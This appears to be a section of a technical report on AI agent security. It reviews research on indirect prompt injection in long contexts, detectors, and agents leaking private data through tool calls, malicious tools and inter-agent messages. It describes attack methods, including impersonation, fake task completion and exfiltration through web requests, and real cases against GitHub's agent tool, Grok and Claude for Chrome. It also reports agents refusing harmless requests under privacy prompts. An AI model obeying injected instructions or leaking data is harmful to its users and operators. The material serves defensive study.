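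These numbers describe the web up to the time of each scan, and attackers' interest is growing. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents. According to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026), the software-security organisation OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the greatest threat to applications built on language models. That ranking is compatible with a tiny *q*, because *q* is an average and the risk may be higher for an agent that someone has chosen to attack.

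Web scans also don't cover tickets, private emails or logs, which may matter more to the support agent. Someone who wants its customer data can send the company a ticket containing an injection instead of planting one on the web and waiting. The agent will probably read the ticket whether it opens ten web pages or 400.

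## How added length affects injections and defences

The support agent may have read 5,000 tokens or 150,000 when it opens a ticket that contains an injection. The previous section's formula uses the same probability *a* that the agent obeys in both cases, but the surrounding text could change that probability. It could make the agent more likely to overlook the attacker's instruction, or it could weaken the agent's defences. To measure the effect, researchers have to keep the injection the same and add only harmless text.

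### The same questions in short and long contexts

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, ran the most direct test. They started with short encyclopedia passages, each paired with a question and an injected instruction, such as one to advertise a product. They then had GPT-5.4-mini write 1,500 to 2,000 words on the same topic to go on each side of the sentence containing the answer, without revealing the answer. This produced 694 questions, each with a short and a long context. The long contexts averaged 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens.

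The team tried five kinds of attack on three open models, first without a defence and then with several simple ones. Two of the defences are guard prompts, a reminder not to follow instructions in the data and a warning that the text may contain malicious content. Another defence repeats the user's task after the data, and the last marks where the outside text begins and ends. The table gives average attack success rates in percent, with the short context first.

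| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.2 → 87.4 | 70.5 → 75.5 | 76.5 → 73.5 |
| Reminder | 89.8 → 85.5 | 43.1 → 81.4 | 70.5 → 71.4 |
| Warning | 85.9 → 87.5 | 51.1 → 80.4 | 64.7 → 59.2 |
| Task repeated after the data | 61.6 → 52.2 | 29.4 → 25.5 | 32.6 → 27.7 |
| Markers around the data | 74.4 → 61.8 | 56.6 → 58.0 | 61.2 → 52.2 |

Without a defence, the extra text hardly changed the attacks' success rates. The plainest attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 70B only rose from 37% to 38%, so high starting rates don't fully explain why the rates stayed flat.

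### Guard prompts

On Llama 3.1 70B, both guard prompts gave useful protection in short contexts but none in long ones. In long contexts, the model followed more injections with the reminder than with no defence. The difference between short and long contexts was largest for an attack that makes it look as if the assistant has already finished the user's task. The reminder cut that attack's success rate from 97% to 23% in short contexts, but in long contexts the reminder cut the rate only to 89%.

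Phan and colleagues attribute this to dilution of the guard prompts, but their results show the effect on only one of the three models. On the small Llama model, the guard prompts barely worked even in short contexts, so added length could not weaken them much. On Qwen3 30B, the warning lowered attack success by 12 points in short contexts and by 14 in long ones.

Dilution is also an incomplete explanation in theory. In the toy model of attention, the ratio between the weights of a guard-prompt token and an injection token is e^(*s*₁ − *s*₂), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their scores, regardless of how much other text there is. If the guard prompt scores one point higher, each of its tokens gets 2.7 times the weight of an injection token, whether the context has 300 tokens or 150,000. Extra text reduces both weights by the same proportion, so something else has to favour the attacker. Distance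 is one candidate, because the guard prompt comes before the data and ends up thousands of tokens from where the model starts its answer.

### Repeating the task

Repeating the task puts the user's request right next to the answer, and on average this defence worked slightly better in long contexts on all three models. But on Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate of the attack that pretends the task is finished rose from 16% to 33% against this defence.

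The defence also weakened against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Phan and colleagues planted an injection near each end of each context and disguised both as text on the document's topic. When the harness repeated the task, this attack succeeded 16% of the time in short contexts and 40% in long ones. With either guard prompt, it succeeded about 98% of the time in long contexts. The team had designed the attack to defeat a filter they had proposed, so an attacker who targeted repeated instructions might do better. However, the disguise depends on the document, so the short and long versions of the attack may not be equally strong.

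Two other studies, taken together, also cast doubt on repeating the task in long contexts. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that repeating the task after a short document cut the success of a combined attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 64–86% to 11–24%, depending on where the injection was. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model and type of attack on documents of several thousand tokens. Repetition lowered average attack success across its six tasks only from 74% to 72%, and a warning lowered it to 73%. The two studies used different documents, tasks and injected instructions, so length may not explain the whole gap.

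Guard prompts may be a poor choice for agents even when the context is short. Phan's team also tested agents with a brief tool output containing an instruction to call a harmful tool. Llama 3.1 70B made the call in 96.5% of its valid responses with no defence, 92.6% with the reminder and 93.8% with the warning. Repeating the task reduced the rate to 12%, but only 78% of the agent's responses were then in a format the harness could use.

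### Longer and more realistic documents

A context of 4,900 tokens is short for an agent. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. It covers four tasks in which an outsider has a motive to cheat: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread. An attack succeeds if, for example, the model gives the paper one of the two highest scores or approves the code change.

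The team tested attacks written by hand and attacks optimised by software with access to the model's internals. The strongest handwritten attack impersonated someone in authority. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, a 2026 model. The attacker's preferred outcome also occurred in 8% of cases with no injection, because some code deserves approval.

The content of an attack can matter far more than the length of the document around it. On GPT-4.1, an older attack that combined several tricks got a link into the email summary 2% of the time, while impersonation did so 68% of the time with the same emails. In the main tests, GPT models received the document in a user message, which may have made the attacks easier because user messages rank above tool output in the instruction hierarchy. Impersonation still sometimes worked when the document arrived as tool output.

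To isolate the effect of length, Liu and colleagues kept the paper, the attack and the model fixed and varied how much of the paper they gave the model. Besides simple defensive prompts, they tested two stronger defences. Meta SecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training to ignore injected instructions. PromptLocate finds and removes injected text before the document reaches the model.

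| Text supplied | No defence | Warning | Task repeated | PromptLocate | Meta SecAlign 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abstract | 92% | 93% | 90% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 90% | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 98% | 96% | 45% | 78% |

The simple prompts failed at every length, so length cannot have caused their failure. The stronger defences worked well on an abstract and much less well on a full paper. Meta SecAlign's resistance comes from training, so a distant guard prompt can't explain its failure. It may have learned to resist injections only in short inputs, but the paper didn't investigate the cause.

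The paper's numbers contain several inconsistencies:

- The text says that this test varied only papers, yet every figure in the full-paper row equals an average over all four tasks. The paper-review results alone are 100% for Meta SecAlign and 56% for PromptLocate, which would make both increases larger.
- In the main table of defences, the undefended rates for emails and code are 97% and 94%. Elsewhere in the paper, these are the rates for Qwen3-8B, while the Llama model that the table is supposed to describe has 70% and 87%.
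- The text gives PromptLocate's attack success rate on the benchmark as 74%, but the table it refers to gives 45%.

None of this reverses the main finding, because Meta SecAlign's 0% on abstracts is far below any figure the paper gives for it on full papers. But the exact size of the increase is unreliable.

These defences don't always fail on long documents. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the combined attack never succeeded against Meta SecAlign in two summarisation tasks, though it succeeded more than half the time in two question-answering tasks. PromptLocate kept the attack's success rate to 5% or less in all six tasks, but it took more than ten minutes per document on average. Even with no attack present, it deleted so much legitimate text that the model's score on one retrieval task fell from 100% to 27%.

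LongPIBench also found that, on real résumés, impersonation succeeded 42% of the time on the ordinary Llama model and 100% of the time on Meta SecAlign. Length alone can't explain this difference. The training meant to protect SecAlign seems to have made it more vulnerable on that task.

### Detectors on long inputs

A detector classifies a document as clean or injected before the agent reads it. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on their synthetic documents. The ranges below cover the four tasks.

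| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT classifier, known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| DeBERTa classifier, embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% |

None of these detectors would be much use to the support agent, because a detector that flags every document or none can't distinguish an attack from a clean document. Geng and colleagues found the same extremes. DataSentinel and Attention Tracker flagged every clean document, while Prompt Guard missed 50% to 99% of injections.

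Length isn't responsible for all of these failures. Chen and colleagues found that a detector from Protect AI, the security company that made the DeBERTa classifier, caught fewer than 1% of plainly worded injections even in short documents. Length is more likely to have weakened Prompt Guard, which caught between 74% and nearly 100% of combined attacks in Chen and colleagues' short documents but only 1% to 50% of them in Geng's long ones.

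Ordinary text can hide an injection from a detector in a way that length alone does not. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared the same injection inside a normal document and inside meaningless padding of equal length. The document lowered the detector's attack score, whereas the padding raised it. Prompt Guard 2's score stayed near zero throughout, although it flagged most clean documents in three of the four LongPIBench tasks.

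One remedy is to split a long document into pieces and check each one, but false alarms then accumulate as attacks do in the exposure formula. If a detector wrongly flags each of *N* independent clean pieces with probability *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a small detector that scans text in 15-word windows, moving forward five words at a time. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 6% of clean texts at 20 words, 31% at 100 words, 86% at 500 words and 100% at 2,000 words.

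The fixed threshold was the problem, since the detector could still tell clean text from injected text almost as well as before. With the strictest threshold, which produced no false alarms on the test documents, it still caught 97% of injections in 2,000-word texts. A 2,000-word document has about 400 windows, so by the formula, limiting false alarms to 1% of such documents requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 40,000 per window.

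A long agent session needs an even stricter threshold. If the support agent's 150,000 tokens amount to 90,000 words, they contain about 18,000 such windows. Even if the detector wrongly flagged only one window in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task would be about 83% if the windows were independent. Because they overlap, the true figure would be somewhat lower. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they divided their long documents into segments. Smaller segments led to fewer missed injections but more false alarms, and no detector did well on both at any segment size.

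Training a detector on relevant material helps more. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested detectors on web pages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 19% to 28% of harmless pages, while a much smaller model trained for the task flagged 1.4% to 7.4% and had a better overall score. The smaller model also cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $19 for the large models. But even with a false alarm rate of 1.4%, an agent that reads 100 harmless pages has about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

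A model that detects an injection may still follow it. On about 20% of pages, Sonnet 5 flagged the injection when asked to look for one but followed it when asked to do the underlying task. GPT-5.5 did so on 2% of pages. Khodayari and colleagues saw models warn about an injection and follow it in the same reply.

### Where the injection sits

Added text also changes an injection's position, and position can matter more than length. In LongPIBench, an impersonation attack made Llama 3.1 8B approve a code change 53% of the time when the injection was in the first line, 85% when it was in the middle and 87% when it was in the last line. For emails, the rates were 62%, 71% and 70%. For résumés, the attack always worked in all three positions.

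The last position had a much bigger advantage in the short documents that Chen and colleagues used. Against Llama 3 8B, a plain injected instruction succeeded 4% of the time at the start, 6% in the middle and 47% at the end. A warning lowered the success rate at the end only to 39%, while repeating the task lowered it to 11%.

New tool output always appears at the end of an agent's context, however long the history is. If these results carry over to agents, an injection is well placed to work when the agent first reads it. Later tool outputs then push it towards the middle, where it may be less effective. Text added after an injection may therefore protect the agent more than text before it.

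Some detectors miss more injections in some parts of a document than in others. Chen and colleagues trained detectors on documents with the injection always at the start, in the middle or at the end. Each did well on attacks in the position it was trained on and worse on attacks elsewhere, though those trained on the middle did best in other positions. The commercial-style detectors also varied with position. For example, Prompt Guard caught 40% of one attack at the start of a document and 86% in the middle.

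Including all three positions in the training data largely solved this problem. A detector trained that way caught at least 92% of each type of attack in every position, but it also flagged 12% of clean documents from a source it hadn't seen in training. Scanning in small windows is another solution, since a window looks the same wherever it occurs, and the detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* did equally well at all five positions tested. However, *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that an injected instruction doesn't have to be in one place.

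### Whether length can bury an injection

The evidence is mixed on whether a long context makes a model overlook an injection. In the paired test without defences, added text lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3 30B by three percentage points overall, and from 58% to 51% for the plainest attack. On Llama 3.1 70B, added text raised the attack success rate.

The best evidence about agents comes from a comparison in Lee's study. Agents did ordinary tasks with email, GitHub and Slack, and the content they read contained a complete injected instruction, with or without 8,000 tokens of filler.

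| Model | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.0% | 35.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 23.5% | 17.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Average | 29.3% | 25.3% |

With 81 cases per model, the four-point drop in the average could easily be chance. GPT-5.1's 17-point drop is harder to dismiss, but Lee and colleagues optimised the attack separately for each condition. The injections with and without filler therefore differed, and the search may have found a better attack in one condition than in the other.

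A lower attack success rate can also mean that the model has stopped working, as in some of Khodayari and colleagues' runs on raw web pages. An overloaded agent that fails to follow an attacker's instructions may also fail at its user's task. Filler is a poor defence, because its benefit is uncertain and it may weaken the operator's own rules.

### How much of the harm falls on the defences

Comparing the rise in attack success with and without a defence gives a rough estimate of how much of the harm comes from lost protection. With the reminder on Llama 3.1 70B, attack success rose by 38 points between the short and long contexts. Without a defence it rose by only 5 points, so about 33 points came from lost protection. LongPIBench's averages are mismatched, so this comparison uses its paper-review results, where attack success rose by 8 points on the undefended model and by 100 on Meta SecAlign.

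In these tests, nearly all of the measurable harm from added length was to defences that had worked in short contexts. Undefended models were about as easy to attack in long contexts as in short ones. Many defences already failed against the attack on a single abstract, and a benchmark made only of long documents would make length look like the cause of those failures.

The split is less clear for the latest commercial models, because much of their defence is part of the model. GPT-5.6 has no separate component, like a detector, that resists injections. If its trained resistance weakens with length, as Meta SecAlign's did, an operator would see the model itself become more vulnerable. We can't tell whether this happens from its 61% rate on long documents, because Liu and colleagues report no matching rate on short ones. GPT-5.1 became less vulnerable with filler in Lee's test, and Meta SecAlign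 is a small model built on a 2024 release, so neither is a reliable guide to GPT-5.6.

The tests also used fairly short contexts. Phan's long contexts are about 3% as long as the support agent's, and each LongPIBench task consists of one document that the model reads once. An agent receives its text in many pieces, acts between them and may encounter an injection at any point. A developer who has measured a defence on short tool outputs should repeat the test with the same injections in a full-length session before relying on the result.

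## How a full context leaks private data

An agent can reveal private data only if the data is in its context or its tools can reach it. The invented support agent could leak the private data in its tickets, logs, code and earlier conversation in four ways. Even without an attacker, it may give a tool more data than the tool needs. A malicious tool may list the context as one of its inputs. A prompt injection may make the agent send data to an outsider. The agent may also copy data into logs, saved notes or messages to other agents, where more people and programs can read it.

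### Sharing more than a task needs

Researchers judge this kind of oversharing by two principles. Under data minimisation, an agent uses sensitive information only if the task requires it. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a social security number, which an agent needs to file its user's taxes but not to buy groceries. Under contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, information should flow only in ways allowed by the setting where it was shared. A customer who puts a phone number in a support ticket expects the support team to see it, but doesn't expect it to reach a search engine.

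The two principles can conflict. An outside contractor may need the full payment log to find a fault, so sending it could satisfy data minimisation. But the customers in the log gave their details to make a payment, and may not expect a contractor to read them.

AgentDAM tests data minimisation with 246 tasks on working copies of a Reddit-style forum, GitLab and a shopping site. Each task comes with a chat, an email or notes that mix what the agent needs with sensitive details it doesn't. In one task, the agent must approve a code change after reading a chat that also mentions a colleague's upcoming absence. GPT-4o checks each of the agent's actions for these sensitive details. The table shows the results with and without a prompt that lists kinds of sensitive information and gives examples of leaving it out.

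| Model | Tasks with a leak | With privacy prompt | Tasks completed | With privacy prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

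The prompt reduced leaks for every model, but the agents completed fewer tasks, mostly because they refused harmless requests. A low leak rate can also mean that an agent didn't get far enough to leak anything. Claude leaked in only 3 of the 114 forum tasks, but it completed only 12. Llama 3.3 is a better example of restraint. It had 13 leaks and completed 27 tasks, while GPT-4o had 67 leaks and completed 32 tasks.

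Most leaks happened when the agent had to write a long text. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. In one run, the user asked for an anonymous post about a family problem, and the agent pasted in the couple's chat, including their names and an employer. The support agent also writes long texts, such as emails and ticket entries, and its context contains a lot of material it could paste into them.

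A model's answer about whether it should share private data can be a poor guide to what it will do. When asked, GPT-4o gave the privacy-protecting answer 91.5% of the time, but it leaked private data in 36.2% of tasks. The paper overstates this gap, though, because its comparison table appears to list the agents' task-completion scores as their privacy scores. With the correct figures, Llama 3.3 protected privacy in 88.2% of tasks, slightly more often than it gave the privacy-protecting answer (81.7%).

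### Rewriting tool calls

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) examined individual tool calls by giving GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B 20 everyday requests that contained personal information. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting calls included at least one private item that the tool didn't need. For a request about the weather for a medical appointment, the call included the clinic's street address and the words "cardiology appointment at 2pm", although the weather service needed only the city. Instructions to protect privacy lowered the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama.

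Li and Xu's remedy is a program that intercepts each call after the model has written it and before the tool receives it. The program searches the call for private items in ten categories, such as health, location and finances. It then reads the tool definition to work out which inputs the tool requires, and changes the call in one of four ways:

- **Removal:** it deletes an optional input that contains private data.
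- **Generalisation:** it replaces a detail with something broader, such as a street address with a city.
- **Substitution:** it inserts a made-up value in a valid format, such as user@example.com.
- **Truncation:** it shortens a value, such as a nine-digit US postcode to five digits.

To measure the benefit, Li and Xu give each call a privacy cost, which is the sum over all detected private items of

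*S* × *E* × *N*

*S* is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. *E* is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data-protection contract. *N* is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. Suppose an agent sends an outside weather service the name of a cancer hospital (4), its street address (3) and its postcode (3). The total is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 without a contract and 8 with one, because a contract lowers *E* to 0.8. If the program replaces the whole location with "New York, NY", the total falls to zero.

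In 307 live calls, rewriting lowered the average leak score from 4.10 to 0.46. The reduction was 81% for Llama, 90% for GPT-4o and 92% for Claude Sonnet. The actual reduction in leaked data may differ, because the score counts only items that the program detects. The program's standard version finds only 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers.

The measure also gives a score of zero to everything in a required input. An email tool needs a message body, so an email that mentions the user's recent job loss for no reason scores zero, and the program leaves it unchanged. An optional step uses GPT-4o to check whether each private item is essential to the task. This raises the reductions to between 85% and 96% but adds about 0.8 seconds to each call. The support agent would need this step because much of what it sends is free text.

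Li and Xu report that every rewritten call remained valid, but this means only that the call had the right format and kept its required inputs. When they ran 20 tasks with simulated tools, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map searches that had lost the address they needed.

### Tools that ask for the context

Rewriting based on a tool's definition works best if the definition is honest, but a malicious tool can be defined as needing everything. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools whose names and descriptions lead an agent to choose them and supply parts of its context as input. The attack works only if the user has installed the tool. Once the agent calls it, the tool's code can forward the input to the attacker.

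The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3-8B, and for GPT-5.1. The copy score covers only the runs in which the agent chose the tool. For text, it measures similarity to the original, where 1 is an exact copy. For the tool list, it is the share of tool names that the agent revealed.

| Data taken | Qwen3-8B chose the tool | Copy score | GPT-5.1 chose the tool | Copy score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
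| User's request | 92% | 0.99 | 71% | 0.95 |
| Conversation history | 89% | 0.85 | 67% | 0.91 |
| List of installed tools | 86% | 0.65 | 85% | 0.84 |

A tool list can reveal what a person works on and which other tools are worth attacking, even though it seems less private than a conversation. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools available, was harder to fool, choosing the malicious tool in 22 of 100 tests. But when it did choose that tool, it gave away most of the conversation history, with a copy score of 0.77.

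Jia and colleagues did not try to steal logs, files or other tool output, which make up most of the support agent's context. In most of their tests, the agent called the malicious tool first, before it had collected anything from other tools. They suggest an attack that triggers later as future work.

Four detectors tested as defences missed 97% to 100% of the malicious tool definitions, which contain no openly hostile instruction. On Llama 3 8B, two kinds of training against injection reduced how often the agent chose a tool that stole the user's request, from 43% to 8% and 10% respectively. But the quality of the inputs it wrote for ordinary tools fell from 3.6 out of 10 to 2.8 and 2.6. The model was already so poor at using tools that the test can't show how much the same training would harm a better one.

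A harness could instead check each tool's inputs for sensitive context. Jia and colleagues argue that strict checks would make agents less useful, because legitimate tools often need some of that context, but they don't measure this effect. The four failed map searches in Li and Xu's test suggest that the effect is real, at least for tools whose main input is private.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

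An attacker can steal data without a malicious tool if the agent obeys text that it reads. Willison calls the combination that makes this possible a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content to carry the instructions and an external channel to send the data out.

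The way out is the easiest of the three to overlook. Besides sending email, an agent can leak data by requesting a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. For example, an injection could tell the support agent to open a web address that contains a customer's account number, and the website's owner could read the number in the server's records. Web access therefore gives the agent both untrusted content and a way out, even if the agent has no email tool. The operator's ban on sending customer data outside the company removes neither, because the ban works only if the model follows it.

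Security researchers have demonstrated such thefts on many real products. Willison describes a 2025 case involving GitHub's official tool for connecting agents to code repositories. The tool could read public issues, which anyone can file, and the user's private repositories. It could also create pull requests, which are proposed code changes. An attacker could write an issue that made the agent copy information from a private repository into a pull request. Denying the agent access to private repositories while it handled public issues would have prevented the theft. A smaller context would not have, because the agent could fetch the private data after reading the issue.

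Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack that could steal a user's chats with Grok, xAI's assistant, when the user asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page. The user did not have to click on anything and saw no warning. The page held encrypted instructions, which security filters could not read but Grok could decrypt by running code. Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, told xAI about the attack in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August.

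If the stolen text came from the current conversation, the user could have limited the loss by opening the page in a new chat. That would not have helped if Grok could also look up older chats.

Attackers can also make an agent collect private data without planting any text for it to read. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Another browser extension could forge a user's click and start one of the agent's built-in tasks, which made it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The private data entered the context only after the attack began, so keeping the context small beforehand would not have stopped it. An attacker would still need a way to get the data out.

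Vendors fixed almost all the cases that Willison lists, usually by blocking the route through which the assistant could send data out. This is often the least disruptive solution, because an assistant that can't read email or web pages is of little use. But no single vendor can apply this fix when users combine tools from several vendors.

### Messages, logs and saved notes

Some systems split a job between a coordinating agent and one or more workers, and whatever the coordinator passes on enters a worker's context. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private data moves this way, using 1,000 scenarios written for the study about healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, such as a diagnosis or an account number, but the task needed only three. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out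 each scenario both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker. The table shows the share of runs in which at least one unneeded field appeared.

| Where it appeared | Single agent | Coordinator and worker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Dividing the work between agents kept more private data out of the final answers but spread it inside the system. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, private data appeared in a message or the shared memory but not in the final answer, so an operator who checked only answers would have missed it. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded private data to tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and it appeared in their logs even more often.

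El Yagoubi and colleagues count data as leaked even if it never left the system, because attackers or service providers may gain access to messages and memory, and because privacy laws also limit internal sharing. The high rate for messages therefore doesn't mean that outsiders obtained the data in two thirds of runs. Copies in logs and saved notes are a particular problem because they outlast the context. Clearing a customer's record from the agent's context doesn't delete the copy in a log.

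The agents seem to routinely pass on far more of their context than the other agent needs, even without an attack. Messages contained unneeded data in 69% of runs without an attack, 71% with a weak attack and 66% with a strong one. These figures show that attacks were not the main cause, which contradicts a note in the paper attributing much of the overall rate to them.

In a set of harder scenarios, a filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48% to 1%, but it had no effect on leaks in messages and memory. When El Yagoubi and colleagues applied a similar filter to messages and memory in 120 scenarios, leaks inside the system fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share data.

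Filters that check one message at a time can also miss private facts that emerge only from a combination of messages. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of three agents that hold different company records. One links customer numbers to names, another links customer numbers to purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three can work out that a customer with no diagnosed heart condition has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and may be worried about heart disease.

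Patil and colleagues tested 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one. They gave the attacker, an agent running Qwen3-32B, a correct plan for what to ask, so the results are close to a worst case. With no special defence, the attacker failed to reach the sensitive conclusion 31% of the time against Qwen3-32B, 34% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% against GPT-5. Only GPT-5 treated the two kinds of scenario differently. Against Qwen and Gemini, the attacker failed exactly as often when the conclusion was harmless, so their figures are not evidence of caution.

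Agents that first reasoned about what the questioner might be trying to infer blocked 89% to 97% of the sensitive conclusions, but harmless questions succeeded less often, falling from 66% to 53% for Gemini. Letting the agents share their question histories and vote on each request worked better overall, blocking 86% to 90% of sensitive conclusions while 66% to 70% of harmless questions succeeded.

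A single agent with a full context already has the separate pieces of information in one place. The support agent's logs may link an account number to a series of declined payments, and a ticket may link the same number to a name. A summary that draws on both could reveal that a named person is short of money, although neither source contains that information on its own.

### Whether holding less data would help

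None of these studies varies only the amount of private data an agent holds, so they can't show how quickly the chance of a leak rises with that amount. But three of their experiments give partial answers.

In one of AgentDAM's tests, a model filtered unneeded data out of the chat or email before the agent saw it. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 36.2% to 14.2%, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 45.5% to 42.7%. This supports keeping less data in the context, although the filter missed some details and the privacy prompt reduced leaks further.

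Jia and colleagues varied the length of the conversation that their malicious tool tried to steal. Length had little effect on how often the agent chose the tool or how accurately the conversation was copied, so the tool would take about twice as much text from a conversation twice as long. Holding more data can therefore make a theft worse even if it doesn't make theft more likely. Suppose the support agent has a 1% chance of leaking everything in its context. The expected loss is 0.01 customer records if it holds one record and 5 if it holds 500.

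An agent that starts with a small context can still leak private data if it can load more. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that filled in web forms for job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical appointments. The user gave the agent a short summary with no unnecessary private data, but the agent could still open fuller records. The websites encouraged visitors to provide extra information, without using hidden instructions.

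Trimming the context too far made the leak worse. When the researchers left one required detail out of the summary, many agents went looking for it, picked up unrelated private data and entered some of that in the form too. In the product-return task, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for excess disclosure rose from 0% with the complete summary to 58.1% with the incomplete one.

This did not happen in every task. In travel bookings, several models disclosed more with the complete summary, and in job applications, three models made up an email address instead of looking for the real one. Each model had only 10 runs per condition, so the results for individual models are imprecise.

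Across six main models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. Telling the agents which sources they could use worked poorly, because 77% of completed tasks still involved a disclosure and only 30% of tasks succeeded. Checking each form just before submission removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering task success any further.

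Similarly, if the support agent loads only one customer's record but can still open the other 499, a missing detail or an injected instruction may lead it to load them anyway.

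## Clearing old content and enforcing rules outside the prompt

After an agent reads a customer's record or a hostile ticket, the harness can remove the text so the model doesn't see it in later steps. The harness can also check each action before carrying it out, which works even if the model no longer follows the rule.

### Clearing old tool output

Anthropic describes context engineering as curating what goes into the limited window. One of the simplest techniques is to clear old tool output. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing starts by default when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. The software keeps the three most recent tool results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. The tool calls, the user's messages and the agent's own replies all stay, so the support agent would still see that it had opened a particular log, but not what the log contained.

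Clearing needs no extra model call, and unlike compaction it preserves the user's instructions word for word. The engineer's request not to restart the payment servers would stay in the context, but a policy that the agent read from a file might be removed, because clearing deletes tool output, starting with the oldest. A developer can avoid this by loading policies through a separate tool and exempting that tool's output from clearing.

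The main cost of clearing old content comes from losing part of the cache. Model companies store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when the next request starts with the same text. Clearing changes the text partway through, so the company has to process everything after that point again. Developers can set a minimum amount to clear each time so that the saving is worth the cost.

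Tool output makes up 113,000 of the support agent's 150,000 tokens. Clearing all of it would raise the rules' share of attention in the earlier toy model from 17% to 46%. This suggests the agent would follow the rules better, but the tests of clearing described below measured only cost and task performance.

### Token savings and task success

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing old content reduced token use by 84% in a 100-turn web search test and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. On a separate set of search tasks, clearing improved performance by 29%, or by 39% when combined with a note-taking tool. The announcement doesn't give the underlying scores. The improvement from clearing may also have come from agents no longer running out of context.

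A worked example on the company's developer site shows that the saving depends on the settings. In *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an agent read four documents of about 41,000 tokens each, took notes, read four more and wrote a comparison. The context peaked at 335,279 tokens without clearing, 96% of them file contents, and at 173,137 with clearing.

Clearing was set to start at 30,000 tokens, but the context stayed far above that because the software always kept the four latest results, whatever their size. The run with clearing also took seven steps instead of five, including two empty calls to the note-taking tool. The model read about 1,017,000 tokens in total with clearing and 1,003,000 without it, so a lower peak doesn't guarantee a lower total. Each version ran only once, so the extra steps may have been due to chance.

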